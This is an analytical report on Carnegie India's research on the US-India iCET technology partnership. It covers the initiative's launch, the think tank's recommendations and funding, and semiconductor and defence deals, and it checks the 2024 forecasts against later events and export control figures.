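# Carnegie India on the US-India technology partnership: iCET, TRUST and after

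## Carnegie India and the launch of iCET, 2022–2023

The US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a programme through which the two governments cooperated on semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, space, defence and other advanced fields. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in Tokyo in May 2022. Their national security advisers launched it in Washington in January 2023, and TRUST succeeded it in February 2025. Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, wrote about the initiative from its first months and ran some of the meetings that contributed to it.

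Carnegie India opened in 2016 as the Indian arm of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution based in Washington. It is legally and financially separate in India and has a staff of about 25, according to a profile by Tata Trusts, an Indian philanthropy that funds it. Three of its authors are most relevant to this section. Rudra Chaudhuri, a historian of Indian diplomacy, directed the centre in these years and has since left the post. Konark Bhandari, a fellow, works on semiconductors, space and export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send certain technology abroad. Arun K. Singh is a former Indian ambassador to the United States.

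Carnegie India co-hosts the annual Global Technology Summit with India's foreign ministry. The theme of the seventh summit, held from 29 November to 1 December 2022, was the geopolitics of technology, as Sharma, Rai and colleagues (2023) record in the centre's report. Carnegie India also convenes Track 1.5 meetings, where officials talk behind closed doors with experts and companies. The name places these meetings between Track 1, which is formal negotiation between governments, and Track 2, which is talk among private citizens. Companies can use them to raise complaints about licences, and officials can try out ideas without committing their governments.

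### How iCET worked

The National Security Council (NSC) in Washington and the National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS) in New Delhi ran the initiative, with help from the State Department and India's foreign ministry. It was not based on a treaty and had no secretariat of its own. Officials divided the work into streams, and the two national security advisers met from time to time to review them.

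The iCET launch took two days. On 30 January 2023 the American and Indian national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, joined US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at an industry roundtable held, according to ThePrint, at the US Chamber of Commerce's US-India Business Council. Executives, investors and researchers told them where regulation was getting in the way. The governments met the next day, and that evening the White House published a fact sheet in which it promised a task force on semiconductors, a mechanism to coordinate quantum research, work on high-performance computers and a roadmap for defence industry. India's foreign ministry issued its own press release on 1 February. A few weeks later Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, found only four substantive official statements about iCET in public,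 including these two, so outsiders who wanted to understand the initiative had to rely on people who had taken part in the meetings.

India TV (2023) reported the declared aims as global growth, economic competitiveness and shared national security, which were broad enough to suit both governments. Their priorities differed, however. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, describe India's main motive as development, meaning factories for strategic technologies and closer ties between Indian and American talent. India also stood to reduce its dependence on a few arms suppliers. The Biden administration wanted deeper strategic ties and supply chains that depended less on China, and some in Washington asked whether India could help the United States win a technological race with Beijing.

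### The recommendations of November 2022

Carnegie India published its first proposals before either government had made its priorities public. *How Washington and New Delhi Can Further Tech Ties* (Chaudhuri, Priyadarshini and colleagues, 2022) covered four fields and followed months of conversations with officials, companies and academics in both countries.

On research, Priyadarshini D. identified a shortage of risk capital. The two countries already had a joint endowment fund for bringing inventions to market, but its budget was at most $3 million a year. She proposed starting with fellowships, hackathons and sector-by-sector dialogues, then building centres to move research from the laboratory to the market, and perhaps creating a dedicated fund. Her models included NATO's €1 billion innovation fund. In the longer run, she wanted a formal joint committee led by the two countries' security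 councils, with working groups beneath it, similar to one the United States and Japan set up in 1988.

In his chapter on space, Bhandari wrote that India had opened the sector to private companies after decades of dominance by its space agency, which began in the 1960s, but foreign investors still could not tell how large a stake the law would allow. He asked India to clarify this in its pending space bill. He also noted that the US-India joint working group on civil space, which dates from 2005, paid little attention to commerce, while a 2018 agreement between India and France provided for a dialogue on the economics of space. He recommended adding companies to the working group, holding joint competitions for space entrepreneurs, and reducing the paperwork for American export licences.

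Arjun Kang Joseph and Shatakratu Sahu noted a large gap between India and the United States in quantum computing. India hoped to build a machine of 50 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) by 2026, and IBM already had one with 127. They suggested that employers forecast the skills they would need and that universities in both countries write a common syllabus to match, with internships in American laboratories. They also proposed a joint fund for shared projects. American help with basic hardware manufacturing would come later, and until then Indian researchers could use American machines through services such as Amazon's Braket.

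The semiconductor chapter, also by Bhandari, made three proposals. The first was joint training, linking India's plan to train about 85,000 engineers with an American programme. The second was to take older generations of chips as seriously as the newest ones. Bhandari wrote that a chip factory has to run at around 95 percent of capacity to cover its costs, and that India had strong demand for the older chips used in payment terminals, security cameras and electric vehicles. The third was to develop a processor together on RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone may use for free. He saw a sign of the standard's value in the fact that eight of the eleven premier members on its technical steering committee had their headquarters in China. The chapter did not address the tension between this and the partnership's aim of reducing dependence on China.

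The best of these proposals are specific about an obstacle and the body that could remove it, as with the foreign investment rule. The research and quantum chapters rely more on new forums and funds, mostly without cost estimates or an order of priority. A second, more disciplined round of proposals came from unofficial discussions that Carnegie India held with officials, investors and companies before the January launch. Chaudhuri, Bhandari and Singh (2023) reported the results in *The U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*. They advised the governments to choose four or five priorities and stick to them. They also wanted an advisory council that would meet online every month, separate annual meetings for the national security advisers and their deputies, and an official on each side to record results. On chips, participants now thought India should spend the next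 two or three years on assembly and testing, the stages after a chip leaves the fab.

### Chaudhuri's case for a framework

Indian and American journalists kept asking Chaudhuri what "the deal" was. Many people were comparing iCET to the civil nuclear agreement of 2008, a single hard-fought bargain that opened nuclear cooperation to India while it kept its nuclear weapons. In his February 2023 article, Chaudhuri tried to explain why iCET had produced no such deal.

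Chaudhuri counted at least eight to ten streams of work, and success means something different in each. In space it means timely licences for Indian start-ups, or exemptions where licences are unavailable. In semiconductors it means persuading American firms to build in a country without an established industry. In quantum research the deals are between universities. No single agreement could settle all of these, so Chaudhuri calls iCET an interlinked framework within which many deals might follow. He rejects the view that it was a new version of the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI), a 2012 effort to ease defence cooperation, because defence was one of several streams.

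His introduction to the November 2022 papers explains why the two countries' security councils should be in charge. A single project can run into several bureaucracies. In Washington, the State Department licenses military technology and the Commerce Department licenses commercial and dual-use goods. In New Delhi, the electronics ministry handles chip subsidies and the defence ministry has its own scheme for start-ups. Each can deal with its own part of a project but has little reason to give ground so that another's project succeeds. A security council can see the whole project, find out where it is stuck and press the ministry responsible. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore expected the two councils to cut through red tape "to an extent". The qualification was sensible because the councils could convene the ministries and press them, but the ministries still had to issue the licences and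 change the rules, as Chaudhuri acknowledged in February.

This arrangement is quick because little of it is fixed, but for the same reason it might not last. Unlike a treaty or a permanent office, which carries on when its founders leave, iCET depended on a few senior people who cared about it, in two countries that would both hold elections in 2024. The February article does not discuss this risk. By June 2023 Chaudhuri, with Bhandari and Singh, was warning that the architects "may well move on or move up". The three asked the governments to find a way to institutionalise the work, but admitted that they did not know how to do so without losing its agility. The debate over that question continued into 2024.

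Chaudhuri writes that deals "do not define the iCET" and that by design it has no single outcome. That is a fair description, but it makes the initiative hard to judge, a problem he does not address. Supporters can credit the framework with any deal that goes through and say it was never about deals if none does. The January proposal for officials who would record results was a better answer to the sceptical journalists, since it would have given them something to check.

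### A bad bet or a good one

The sharpest challenge came from Ashley Tellis, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington who had helped bring about the nuclear agreement as an official under George W. Bush. In *America's Bad Bet on India*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 1 May 2023, Tellis (2023) argued that Washington was arming and equipping India in the hope of a return that would not come.

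Tellis writes that India "will never involve itself in any U.S. confrontation with Beijing" unless its own security is directly at stake. If war broke out in East Asia or the South China Sea, he expects that India would want the United States to win and might offer tacit support, but would be unlikely to fight. He gives three reasons. India shares a long border with China, so Beijing can hurt it at close range. India is also much weaker than China, whose economy he put at four to five times the size of India's in an interview that month for the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-India Relations, With Ashley J. Tellis*. Finally, India does not want to be anyone's junior partner. It refuses to join combined military operations outside a United Nations mandate, so it has not invested in the close integration with American forces that a joint campaign would need.

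Tellis still supported the partnership. In the interview he said India would coordinate diplomatically, hold military exercises with the United States, offer other Asian states an alternative to China and help to diversify supply chains. He wanted Washington to help India stand up to China on its own and to expect no more than that. Four years earlier, *New Delhi Remains Washington's Best Hope in Asia* (Tellis and Blackwill 2019) had similarly called for a partnership without expectation of an alliance. Tellis later told Foreign Policy that the 2023 headline was "melodramatic" and overstated his argument.

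Six weeks after Tellis's essay and just before Modi's state visit to Washington, *India and the United States' Good Bet* (Bhandari, Singh and Chaudhuri 2023) called iCET the best structured bet between the two countries. The title reads like a reply to Tellis, but the text never mentions him or predicts what India would do in a war between the United States and China. Most of the paper describes visits, workshops, a memorandum on chip supply chains and a nearly complete agreement to build American jet engines in India, and then makes proposals, including an iCET visa and a research fund that could start at $5 million a year. Bhandari, Singh and Chaudhuri agree outright with Tellis about alliance, writing that India "is not and will not be an 'ally'".

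So the two essays do not contradict each other on the question of war, and they judge the partnership by different results. Tellis argues that American help will not secure India's military support against China, while Bhandari and colleagues expect the initiative to produce deals, technology and trade. A reader could accept both conclusions and still think it worthwhile for the United States to help India, provided Washington valued a stronger India for its own sake.

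They disagree about why the DTTI had disappointed. Tellis blames Washington's hesitation to release technology and American firms' view that India offered too little business to justify handing over their designs. Both problems would remain in 2023. Bhandari and his co-authors suggest that the effort came too early, when relations between Washington and Beijing were still fairly cordial, and that rivalry with China had since removed the main obstacle. If Tellis is right, iCET would meet the same reluctance from companies however poor US-China relations were.

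The June essay comes closest to giving India a wartime role in a passage on factories. The war in Ukraine had run down American stocks of munitions, and the essay describes a possible future in which India counts as a "domestic source" under the US Defense Production Act and helps produce them. Tellis does not discuss this case, but his premises suggest that an Indian government anxious not to provoke Beijing might hesitate to keep shipping munitions to the United States during a war with China, when the arrangement would matter most. Neither essay settles whether India would continue the shipments.

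### Participation and funding

Carnegie India took part in discussions about iCET's agenda as well as studying the initiative. Bhandari told Tata Trusts that the agency in charge of iCET had approached the centre for ideas on a possible agenda, and that a few weeks later the centre brought together officials, academics, investors and companies to discuss one. In his February 2023 article, Chaudhuri nevertheless describes his view as one from the "outside". The word is defensible because he held no government post, but it understates the centre's involvement. Chaudhuri and Bhandari are more open about this in their 2024 paper, where they call their method "participant observation", an anthropological term for studying a group by joining in its life, and say that they took part in agenda-setting meetings with the people running the initiative.

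That access makes their work useful for understanding what officials and companies wanted and where projects got stuck. Their work is a weaker basis for deciding whether iCET deserves the credit for what followed, because they had a stake in the answer and many of their sources are anonymous. They concede part of this, writing that it is "hard, if not impossible" to separate iCET's effect on export controls from that of two decades of earlier effort.

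Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* page lists the donors to the programme that produced this research, including Tata Trusts, the Indian software company TCS, and the Indian arms of Intel, Qualcomm, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The foreign ministry hosts the Global Technology Summit and supports it financially. The page mentions TRUST, so it dates from 2025 or later, and it gives no amounts or years.

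The Tata connection is relevant because the 2024 paper names Tata Electronics as the builder of a chip factory in Gujarat and calls the entry of Indian conglomerates into the industry "encouraging". The paper's acknowledgements thank reviewers and officials and mention no donors. Neither the programme page nor the Tata Trusts profile explains how the philanthropy and the chipmaker are related. The one grant the profile describes in any detail paid for training young people from smaller cities in public policy. The American companies have a more direct interest, since several sell the chips and computing services that export controls govern. The November 2022 papers had suggested Intel as a sponsor for fellowships, and Microsoft and Google as partners in a quantum centre.

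Nothing in the articles shows that a donor changed a conclusion. But the donors' interests and the authors' own involvement both push towards more cooperation and lighter controls, which is a reason for caution when the authors report success. The Tata name is a poor guide to anyone's views. Tellis held the Carnegie Endowment's Tata Chair for Strategic Affairs when he published his warning about India.

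## The October 2024 assessment and how its forecasts held up

Chaudhuri and Bhandari published their assessment of iCET on 23 October 2024, two weeks before the American presidential election. Some people involved were already complaining of "iCET fatigue", and congressional staff in Washington wanted to know what more India could contribute. Chaudhuri and Bhandari concluded that the initiative was producing results.

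They measure progress against the joint statement that Biden and Modi issued in June 2023, during Modi's state visit to Washington. They quote its promises field by field and use later fact sheets and interviews to find out what came of each one. They divide the results into observable outcomes, which readers can check against the statement, such as whether a company has started to build, and "momentum", which covers fields with no clear result yet. They admit that nobody can quantify or falsify their judgements about momentum. The distinction is a good one, but they do not label their findings by kind, so readers have to sort them for themselves.

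The statements are also an imperfect yardstick. Officials told the authors that negotiators "pad" them, although the authors found nothing false. More seriously, governments choose what goes in, and they like to include deals that companies have already decided to make, which makes the list fairly easy to deliver on. The June 2023 statement, for example, welcomed Micron's announcement of a chip plant. The paper also leaves out quantum computing, critical minerals, clean energy and most of telecoms, so its "yes" covers only part of iCET.

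### Credit for older deals

Several of the largest deals in the paper are older than iCET. The sale of American drones to India goes back to at least 2016, and the two countries had discussed jet engines a decade before. Reviewers of the draft (the authors thank three, including Tellis) asked whether such deals should count at all. After checking their notes from meetings in 2022, Chaudhuri and Bhandari replied that officials had designed iCET to revive stalled agreements as well as to make new ones. That establishes what the officials intended, but to show that iCET had an effect, the authors would need some idea of what would have happened without it, and they write that it is "impossible for us to make such judgments".

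The October 2024 assessment calls the leadership of the two security councils "critical" to reviving the drone sale, and says the change in relations after iCET began was "instrumental" in reviving older projects. Both are claims about what would have happened otherwise, and they rest mostly on the word of officials who worked on the initiative. One official interviewed for the assessment said India would not have signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon, without iCET. That may be right, but people tend to think well of projects they have worked on. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that many of the promised things happened while iCET was running, and that those involved believed it had helped.

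### Micron's plant in Gujarat

Micron, an American memory-chip maker, began building a plant at Sanand in Gujarat in September 2023. The plant is for assembly, testing, marking and packaging (ATMP), the steps that turn finished silicon wafers into usable chips. The project costs $2.75 billion, of which Micron pays $825 million. The Indian government and the state of Gujarat cover the rest, about $1.93 billion, or 70 percent of the total. Under the plan, the plant would create up to 5,000 direct jobs, at roughly $385,000 of public money each. The figure is about $96,000 if the 15,000 "community" jobs in the same announcement are included.

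India had already opened its chip subsidies to assembly and testing plants as well as fabs, the factories that make chips on wafers. Besides paying subsidies, it exempted imported materials and equipment from certain taxes and gave Micron an advance pricing agreement, which settles beforehand how the tax authorities will treat a company's international transactions and so avoids later disputes. Such agreements have existed in India since 2012 and can take up to six years to negotiate, but Micron got one in less than six months. This comparison with normal practice is the paper's best evidence that something had changed in New Delhi, though it does not identify the cause. The Prime Minister's Office was following the project closely, and India badly wanted a first big chip investor with or without iCET.

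China also played a part in bringing Micron to India. In May 2023 its internet regulator declared that Micron's products posed "serious network security risks", which the press interpreted as retaliation for American industrial policy. The two sides had repaired relations by November, but insiders told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that the damage was done. The two think it unlikely that Micron would have come to India without the tensions between Washington and Beijing. But the Chinese ruling came only a month before the joint statement that welcomed the plant, so it probably strengthened a plan that was already well advanced.

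The authors concede that Micron's investment was "not a direct result" of iCET and that experts might give iCET almost no credit for it. A 70 percent subsidy, a fast tax deal and a hostile regulator in China gave Micron plenty of other reasons to choose India. The case for iCET is stronger for what followed, since the authors say it gave officials and companies confidence, but the other American projects were still at an early stage. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, had promised to train 60,000 Indian engineers and expected to reach about 2,800 in 2024. Applied Materials, another equipment maker, had opened the first part of a planned $400 million engineering centre, where it hoped to cut the testing of new machines from up to two years to six months.

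### The argument over subsidies

Some economists think India should stay out of chipmaking. They argue that a subsidy race with richer countries could be "ruinous", that chip plants create few jobs for the money, and that the government is attracted to prestige projects. Electronics specialists add that Southeast Asia is far ahead. Intel opened its first Malaysian plant in 1972, and its largest assembly and test factory is in Vietnam.

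Chaudhuri and Bhandari accept that the money might do more for employment elsewhere, but argue that chip subsidies also buy geopolitical position and resilience, so they should not be judged on jobs alone. They also question how safe the Southeast Asian alternative is. Many of the firms that moved there during the US-China trade war are Chinese contractors, and someone could tamper with a chip while packaging it. Several firms in the region have been reluctant to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from local networks. Under the region's trade agreement with China, goods with mostly Chinese content can also count as the product of another member.

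This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the plants by employment. It doesn't fully justify the price, because the authors never say how much resilience $1.93 billion buys or who gets it. Micron's customers around the world benefit from a plant outside China, while Indian taxpayers pay most of the cost. India might still benefit overall if suppliers and skilled work follow, as the authors expect, but that economic argument needs economic evidence.

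### Defence, secure chips and AI

The paper's verdicts on defence are favourable. On 15 October 2024, eight days before it came out, India signed an agreement to buy 31 MQ-9B surveillance drones from the American company General Atomics. Whoever deserves the credit, the contract was a real result, because the sale had faced months of hard questions in Congress while Washington was dealing with an alleged assassination plot on American soil, purportedly sanctioned by someone in India's security forces.

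Officials, experts and companies planned the new India-US Defence Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X) in weekly calls from April 2023 and launched it that June to bring together start-ups, investors, universities and the two defence ministries. It had held three summits by September 2024. The authors judge that it was doing what it had promised, chiefly because American investors and Indian firms now knew about each other. They believe investments followed but give no totals. A joint fund discussed since the summer of 2023 still did not exist.

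GE Aerospace and Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft maker, agreed in June 2023 to work towards making GE's F414 jet engine in India. Congress raised no objection. According to press reports, India would receive 80 percent of the technology, up from 58 percent in talks a decade earlier. The authors concluded that the governments had done their part and that the two companies now had to finish the deal.

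Biden and Modi had also announced a "national security fab" in September 2024, in which two Indian firms would work with the US Space Force. It would make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips for both countries' militaries and for civilian uses such as high-speed trains. Chaudhuri and Bhandari compare it with the Trusted Foundry Program, through which the Pentagon tried from the mid-2000s to buy secure chips from approved factories. Pentagon officials said in 2020 that it had failed. From interviews, the authors give four reasons:

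- The Pentagon bought small numbers of many different chips, and military orders never exceeded 2 percent of any approved factory's sales.
- The paperwork for approval was so heavy that Intel, Samsung and TSMC stayed out.
- Many suppliers had no long-term contract, or even a guaranteed year of business.
- Government orders alone could not pay for upgrades when the military wanted more advanced chips.

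They think the Indian plan avoids the main trap because the fab would also sell to commercial customers. If those customers appear, this would address the first problem and perhaps the fourth, but not the problems with approvals or contracts. They based their confidence on press reports about a plant that did not yet exist.

The October 2024 assessment was most critical of progress on AI. The 2023 statement had promised a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technology, and a US effort to make high-performance computing easier to export. The assessment found that little had happened beyond Track 1.5 meetings, one of which Carnegie India itself had hosted in December 2023.

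### Three options for running iCET

Chaudhuri and Bhandari were less sure in October 2024 than in June 2023 that iCET needed to be made more permanent. They offered three options without choosing one.

The most cautious is to give India's foreign ministry and the State Department a formal role beside the two security councils. A second is to copy the European Union's trade and technology councils, with several ministries in joint charge. More ministries would then have a stake in success, though the people pushing for change might get lost among them. The most radical is to treat iCET as a three-year "incubator" that had done its job, and to build something else with the new administration. (January 2025 would in fact have been only two years after the launch.)

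ThePrint's *Carnegie India report on iCET highlights successes & strategic path forward* summed this up as advice against over-institutionalising, which is firmer than anything the authors wrote. Their evidence points towards the cautious option. They call the Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls one of iCET's most consequential results, partly because permanent ministries run it, and INDUS-X is housed in a defence agency on each side. Those arrangements had a better chance of outlasting a change of staff than a working relationship between two national security advisers.

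### The forecasts two years on

The paper contains several predictions specific enough to check, along with a cautious judgement about the engine deal.

| Judgement in October 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| India could attract eight to ten ATMP units by 2026 | Ten chip projects of all kinds had approval by August 2025; three plants had opened in 2026 by early July |
| Micron's plant would "likely" be ready by 2025 | Production began in 2026 |
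| India would announce an AI safety institute, "perhaps" by the end of 2024 | The government announced one on 30 January 2025 |
| Nothing suggested that the F414 engine deal was off track | The companies had settled technical terms by April 2026, with the commercial contract still to come |

Whether the ATMP forecast held up depends on what "attract" means. *India's Semiconductor Mission* (Bhandari, 2025) counted ten projects approved by the government agency of that name. At least one, Tata's $10 billion project, is a fab, so no more than nine could have been ATMP units. If the forecast was about approvals, it was close. Far fewer plants are operating. CG Semi's plant, also at Sanand, started commercial production in July 2026. By the government's count, it was the third chip plant of any kind to open that year (Hsiao, 2026, *India launches third semiconductor plant as CG Semi begins commercial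 production*).

Chaudhuri and Bhandari's jobs forecast looks too high. They suspected that eight to ten units could provide up to 60,000 direct jobs, or 6,000 to 7,500 each. Micron planned for 5,000 at most, and its plant is a large one. CG Semi's plant cost $870 million, less than a third as much as Micron's, and can package 200 million chips a year at first, as Stan (2026) reported in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*.

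Micron was late by months rather than years. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, confirmed in September 2026 that Sanand had begun production earlier that year, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (*Micron began production at Sanand, India, earlier this year*, 2026). He also promised to expand output several times over in 2027 (Business Standard, *Micron to scale up semiconductor assembly, testing in India next year*, 2026). The target is hundreds of millions of chips (Kumar, *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand, Gujarat*, 2026). Micron's figure of more than 7,000 direct employees covers all its work in India, so it doesn't show whether the plant has produced the 5,000 jobs that helped to justify the subsidy.

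The engine deal has moved more slowly than the October 2024 assessment suggested. In February 2025 the two sides had still not agreed which technologies HAL would receive. A GE source told Janes, a defence publisher, that technical discussions were "under review by the two governments", so the governments had not finished their part after all. The technical agreement came in 2026, and Aviation Today reported that the companies expected to sign a commercial contract later that year. Officials told News Arena India (2026) that India would get nearly 80 percent of the manufacturing technology. domain-b's *Breaking the engine barrier* (2026) advised caution about that figure because neither side had publicly confirmed it in detail.

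Price is another obstacle. GE asked for around three times the earlier price for F414 engines to power prototypes of India's planned stealth fighter, according to *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters* (Rana, 2026). The article also shows that the 2024 paper wrongly includes an order for 99 engines in its account of the F414 deal. Those engines are F404s, an older type that HAL ordered in 2021 for a different version of its Tejas fighter.

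The F404 order is a useful warning because the engines came late even though the contract had been signed long before. Better relations between two governments can produce permission to sell an engine, but they don't ensure that GE builds it on time. The first engine arrived in March 2025, a year after HAL was due to deliver the first finished aircraft. By June 2026 GE had supplied six, one of which failed inspection, and HAL was claiming damages for the delay. Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace delivers 4 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026) reported a further batch in October.

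Chaudhuri and Bhandari had also warned that trouble over American licences could push India towards other suppliers, including France. By August 2026, Britain's Rolls-Royce and France's Safran were competing to help develop India's next fighter engine (Pasricha 2026, *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine*). This fits the warning but does not confirm it, because only a handful of countries have the technology India wants, and India would have reason to compare suppliers even if American licences were easy to get.

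### India's chip programme since 2024

Bhandari's August 2025 article is more optimistic than the 2024 paper. He writes that India's latest attempt to build a chip industry, which began in December 2021, was going well "and without major hiccups". He contrasts it with the approach of China, which has spent far more and tries to replace foreign technology, while India pays large foreign companies to come and hopes their suppliers will follow. The Indian programme had a budget of about $10 billion, though Bhandari could not establish how much was left.

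Much of the article is about why so many projects go to Gujarat. Bhandari points to the state's semiconductor policy, which was the first in India, a 900-square-kilometre industrial zone at Dholera near two ports, Micron's suppliers, and a record of getting projects built. He prefers these explanations to a push from the top, which many people suspect because Gujarat is Modi's home state. He shows convincingly that money alone does not explain the choice. Gujarat adds 40 percent to the central government's capital support, while Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh add 50 percent. Uttar Pradesh lets total support reach the full eligible cost of a project but, in his judgement, has still not attracted a major chip company.

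But this evidence does not rule out political steering. Companies that pass over the most generous states could be responding to good administration elsewhere or to a hint from New Delhi. The record also includes failures. In 2022, Karnataka signed a memorandum for a $3 billion project involving the chipmaker Tower Semiconductor, but the investment never came.

Bhandari's main worry is that foreign companies often own the intellectual property in chips designed in India. About 20 percent of the world's chip designers work there, but they often follow those companies' specifications. Three American firms supply the software that designers use. He suggests that India look for products where no country leads yet, such as new medical diagnostic devices, and consider making simpler design tools of its own. The first idea is easier to act on than the second, but he doesn't estimate the cost of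 either and says the wider job falls outside the chip agency's remit.

Shruti Mittal, a research analyst at Carnegie India, was more doubtful about the partnership with the United States. By May, when Mittal (2026) wrote *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, the two governments had made many declarations, but she found that three practical problems remained.

The American office that handles export licences is short of staff and now focuses more on enforcement, so routine approvals for India appear to be slower. Companies also need a licence to take technology abroad temporarily and show it to possible partners. American firms seem to get these licences for India faster than Indian firms get them for the United States, and Mittal attributes the Indian firms' delay to Indian procedures. She proposes regular meetings between the licensing authorities and wider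 use of advance clearance for trusted companies, which would no longer need a licence for each shipment.

Another is an American fear that India could become a "second China", acquiring technology from its partners and then competing with them. Indian companies reject the idea. Mittal does not think India's record justifies suspicion, but she prefers written rules to good faith and suggests agreements on who owns jointly developed inventions and how each side tracks the use of sensitive technology. These agreements would also help with the ownership problem Bhandari describes, if Indian firms could bargain for a real share.

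The third problem, which Mittal considers more consequential than licensing, is that nobody has clearly explained how companies on both sides will make money. India is concentrating on older types of chip for cars, aircraft and consumer electronics, but American investors stand to gain more from advanced chips, where India is not yet competitive. Design is the easiest place to start because both countries are already good at it. In manufacturing, she favours having Indian firms first make existing products with a foreign partner and later use the revenue to develop new ones together.

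Public money for the next stage was uncertain in both countries. In 2024 Chaudhuri and Bhandari criticised the State Department for ordering a second study of India's chip industry before releasing money from an American fund, because industry groups had already done one. By May 2026 the preliminary assessment appeared to be complete, but the US government had not publicly said what funding or projects would follow. India had not settled the successor to its first round of subsidies, including a scheme that would let foreign firms do research with Indian partners. Mittal expects the final terms to determine how much more American companies invest. Public funds covered about 70 percent of the cost of Micron's plant, so any company considering a similar investment has good reason to wait for the final terms.

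## Export controls, from licences to AI chip caps, 2023–2025

Chaudhuri and Bhandari reported in their October 2024 paper that Indian companies described American export controls as the main obstacle to working with American firms.

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. Nearly everything under ITAR needs a licence, and the controls still apply after export, so an Indian company that builds an ITAR part into its own product needs American consent before selling that product to a third country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial goods and "dual-use" ones, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides whether an EAR item needs a licence based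 on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that it considers a security risk. Suppliers need a licence to send these organisations goods that other buyers in the same country might receive without one.

Licensing frustrates Indian firms even when approval is likely, because the American seller normally makes the application and the buyer has to wait on a process it cannot see or speed up. Someone also has to work out which set of rules applies and how to classify the item. A large manufacturer employs people to do this, but a start-up may not know that it needs them.

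India was also a target of these rules after its nuclear tests in 1998, when the United States put many Indian government bodies and companies on the Entity List and required a licence for everything under the EAR that went to them. In *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations*, Jaishankar (2025) recalls that access to strategic technology was a major reason for the nuclear agreement the two countries began negotiating in 2005. Twenty years later, he still thought it crucial to reduce or harmonise the controls. The Hindustan Times ran his article under a headline about ending the "License Raj", the Indian name for the permits that once governed the country's own private businesses.

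### A dialogue in place of a waiver

iCET did not bring the blanket waiver from ITAR that some people in India had hoped for. Australia and the United Kingdom obtained broad exemptions in 2024 under AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. Both are American allies, and US law required them to have export controls comparable to America's to qualify. India is not an ally and does not want to be one, so it had a weak claim to the same treatment.

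The two governments instead set up a Strategic Trade Dialogue, which first met in June 2023. It let the officials who write and apply the rules meet regularly to discuss particular difficulties, and licensing workshops explained the rules to companies. This was more modest than a waiver, but probably more useful to companies whose problem was the EAR, since an ITAR waiver would not have helped them.

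The controls also affected what the partnership could attempt. A month before the October paper, Bhandari (2024) wrote in *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* that closer relations had shaped the American rules, and that the rules might in turn shape the partnership.

### What the licensing figures leave out

Chaudhuri and Bhandari use several figures to argue that the controls are less of a barrier than Indian companies believe. Fewer than 0.5 percent of American exports to India need an EAR licence. The number of Indian organisations on the Entity List has fallen from about 300 to single digits. Some licences are now issued in three to four months.

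The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because the total includes goods such as coal, which make up much of what the United States sells to India and do not need a licence. The share of advanced technology exports that need a licence would be more informative, since unrestricted trade in coal does not help a company that wants a restricted sensor. The figure also leaves out exports under ITAR, where licences are the norm.

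The number of Indian organisations on the Entity List has fallen, but the decline began long before iCET. President Barack Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on export control reforms in November 2010. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*, the first rule to carry out that agreement, removed India's defence and space bodies from the list and took India out of three groups of countries that face tighter controls.

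Chaudhuri and Bhandari put refusals at 500 to 800 in 40,000 applications and call this 1 percent. The correct figure is 1.25 to 2 percent, which is still low. A bigger problem is that the rate covers only companies that applied, so it could be low because the system deters all but the safest applicants. It misses start-ups that give up after seeing the forms and American suppliers that decide an Indian order isn't worth the trouble. Applications that officials return without acting on them don't count as refusals either.

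In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed India in Country Group A:5, whose members have the widest access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. This level of access, often called STA-1, lets American companies ship many controlled items without an individual licence if they meet certain conditions, including getting a written undertaking from the buyer. According to the paper, India's trade under STA-1 came to $7.7 million in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries.

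That comparison sets one country against all the others combined. The $1.3 billion averages about $36 million for each of the 36 other countries in the group, so India used the exception about a fifth as much as the average member, which is still very little for an economy of its size. Companies may not know about the exception, its paperwork may put them off, or India may buy fewer of the goods it covers. If either of the first two explanations is right, India already has permissions it does not use, and help with using them would achieve more than further concessions from Washington.

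### Pre-cleared buyers and the Russian question

Chaudhuri and Bhandari therefore propose a legal aid cell to guide small firms through the rules, which would be cheap and would need no change in American law. They also want the United States to loosen its controls on spacecraft parts and infrared sensors, where Indian companies have a commercial interest.

Their other main proposal is that Washington approve more Indian companies as Validated End-Users. The American government examines each company once, including how it will use and protect the goods, and suppliers can then send it the approved items without a new licence each time. This is more useful to a factory or laboratory that places regular orders than to a start-up making its first purchase, so the legal aid cell matters too.

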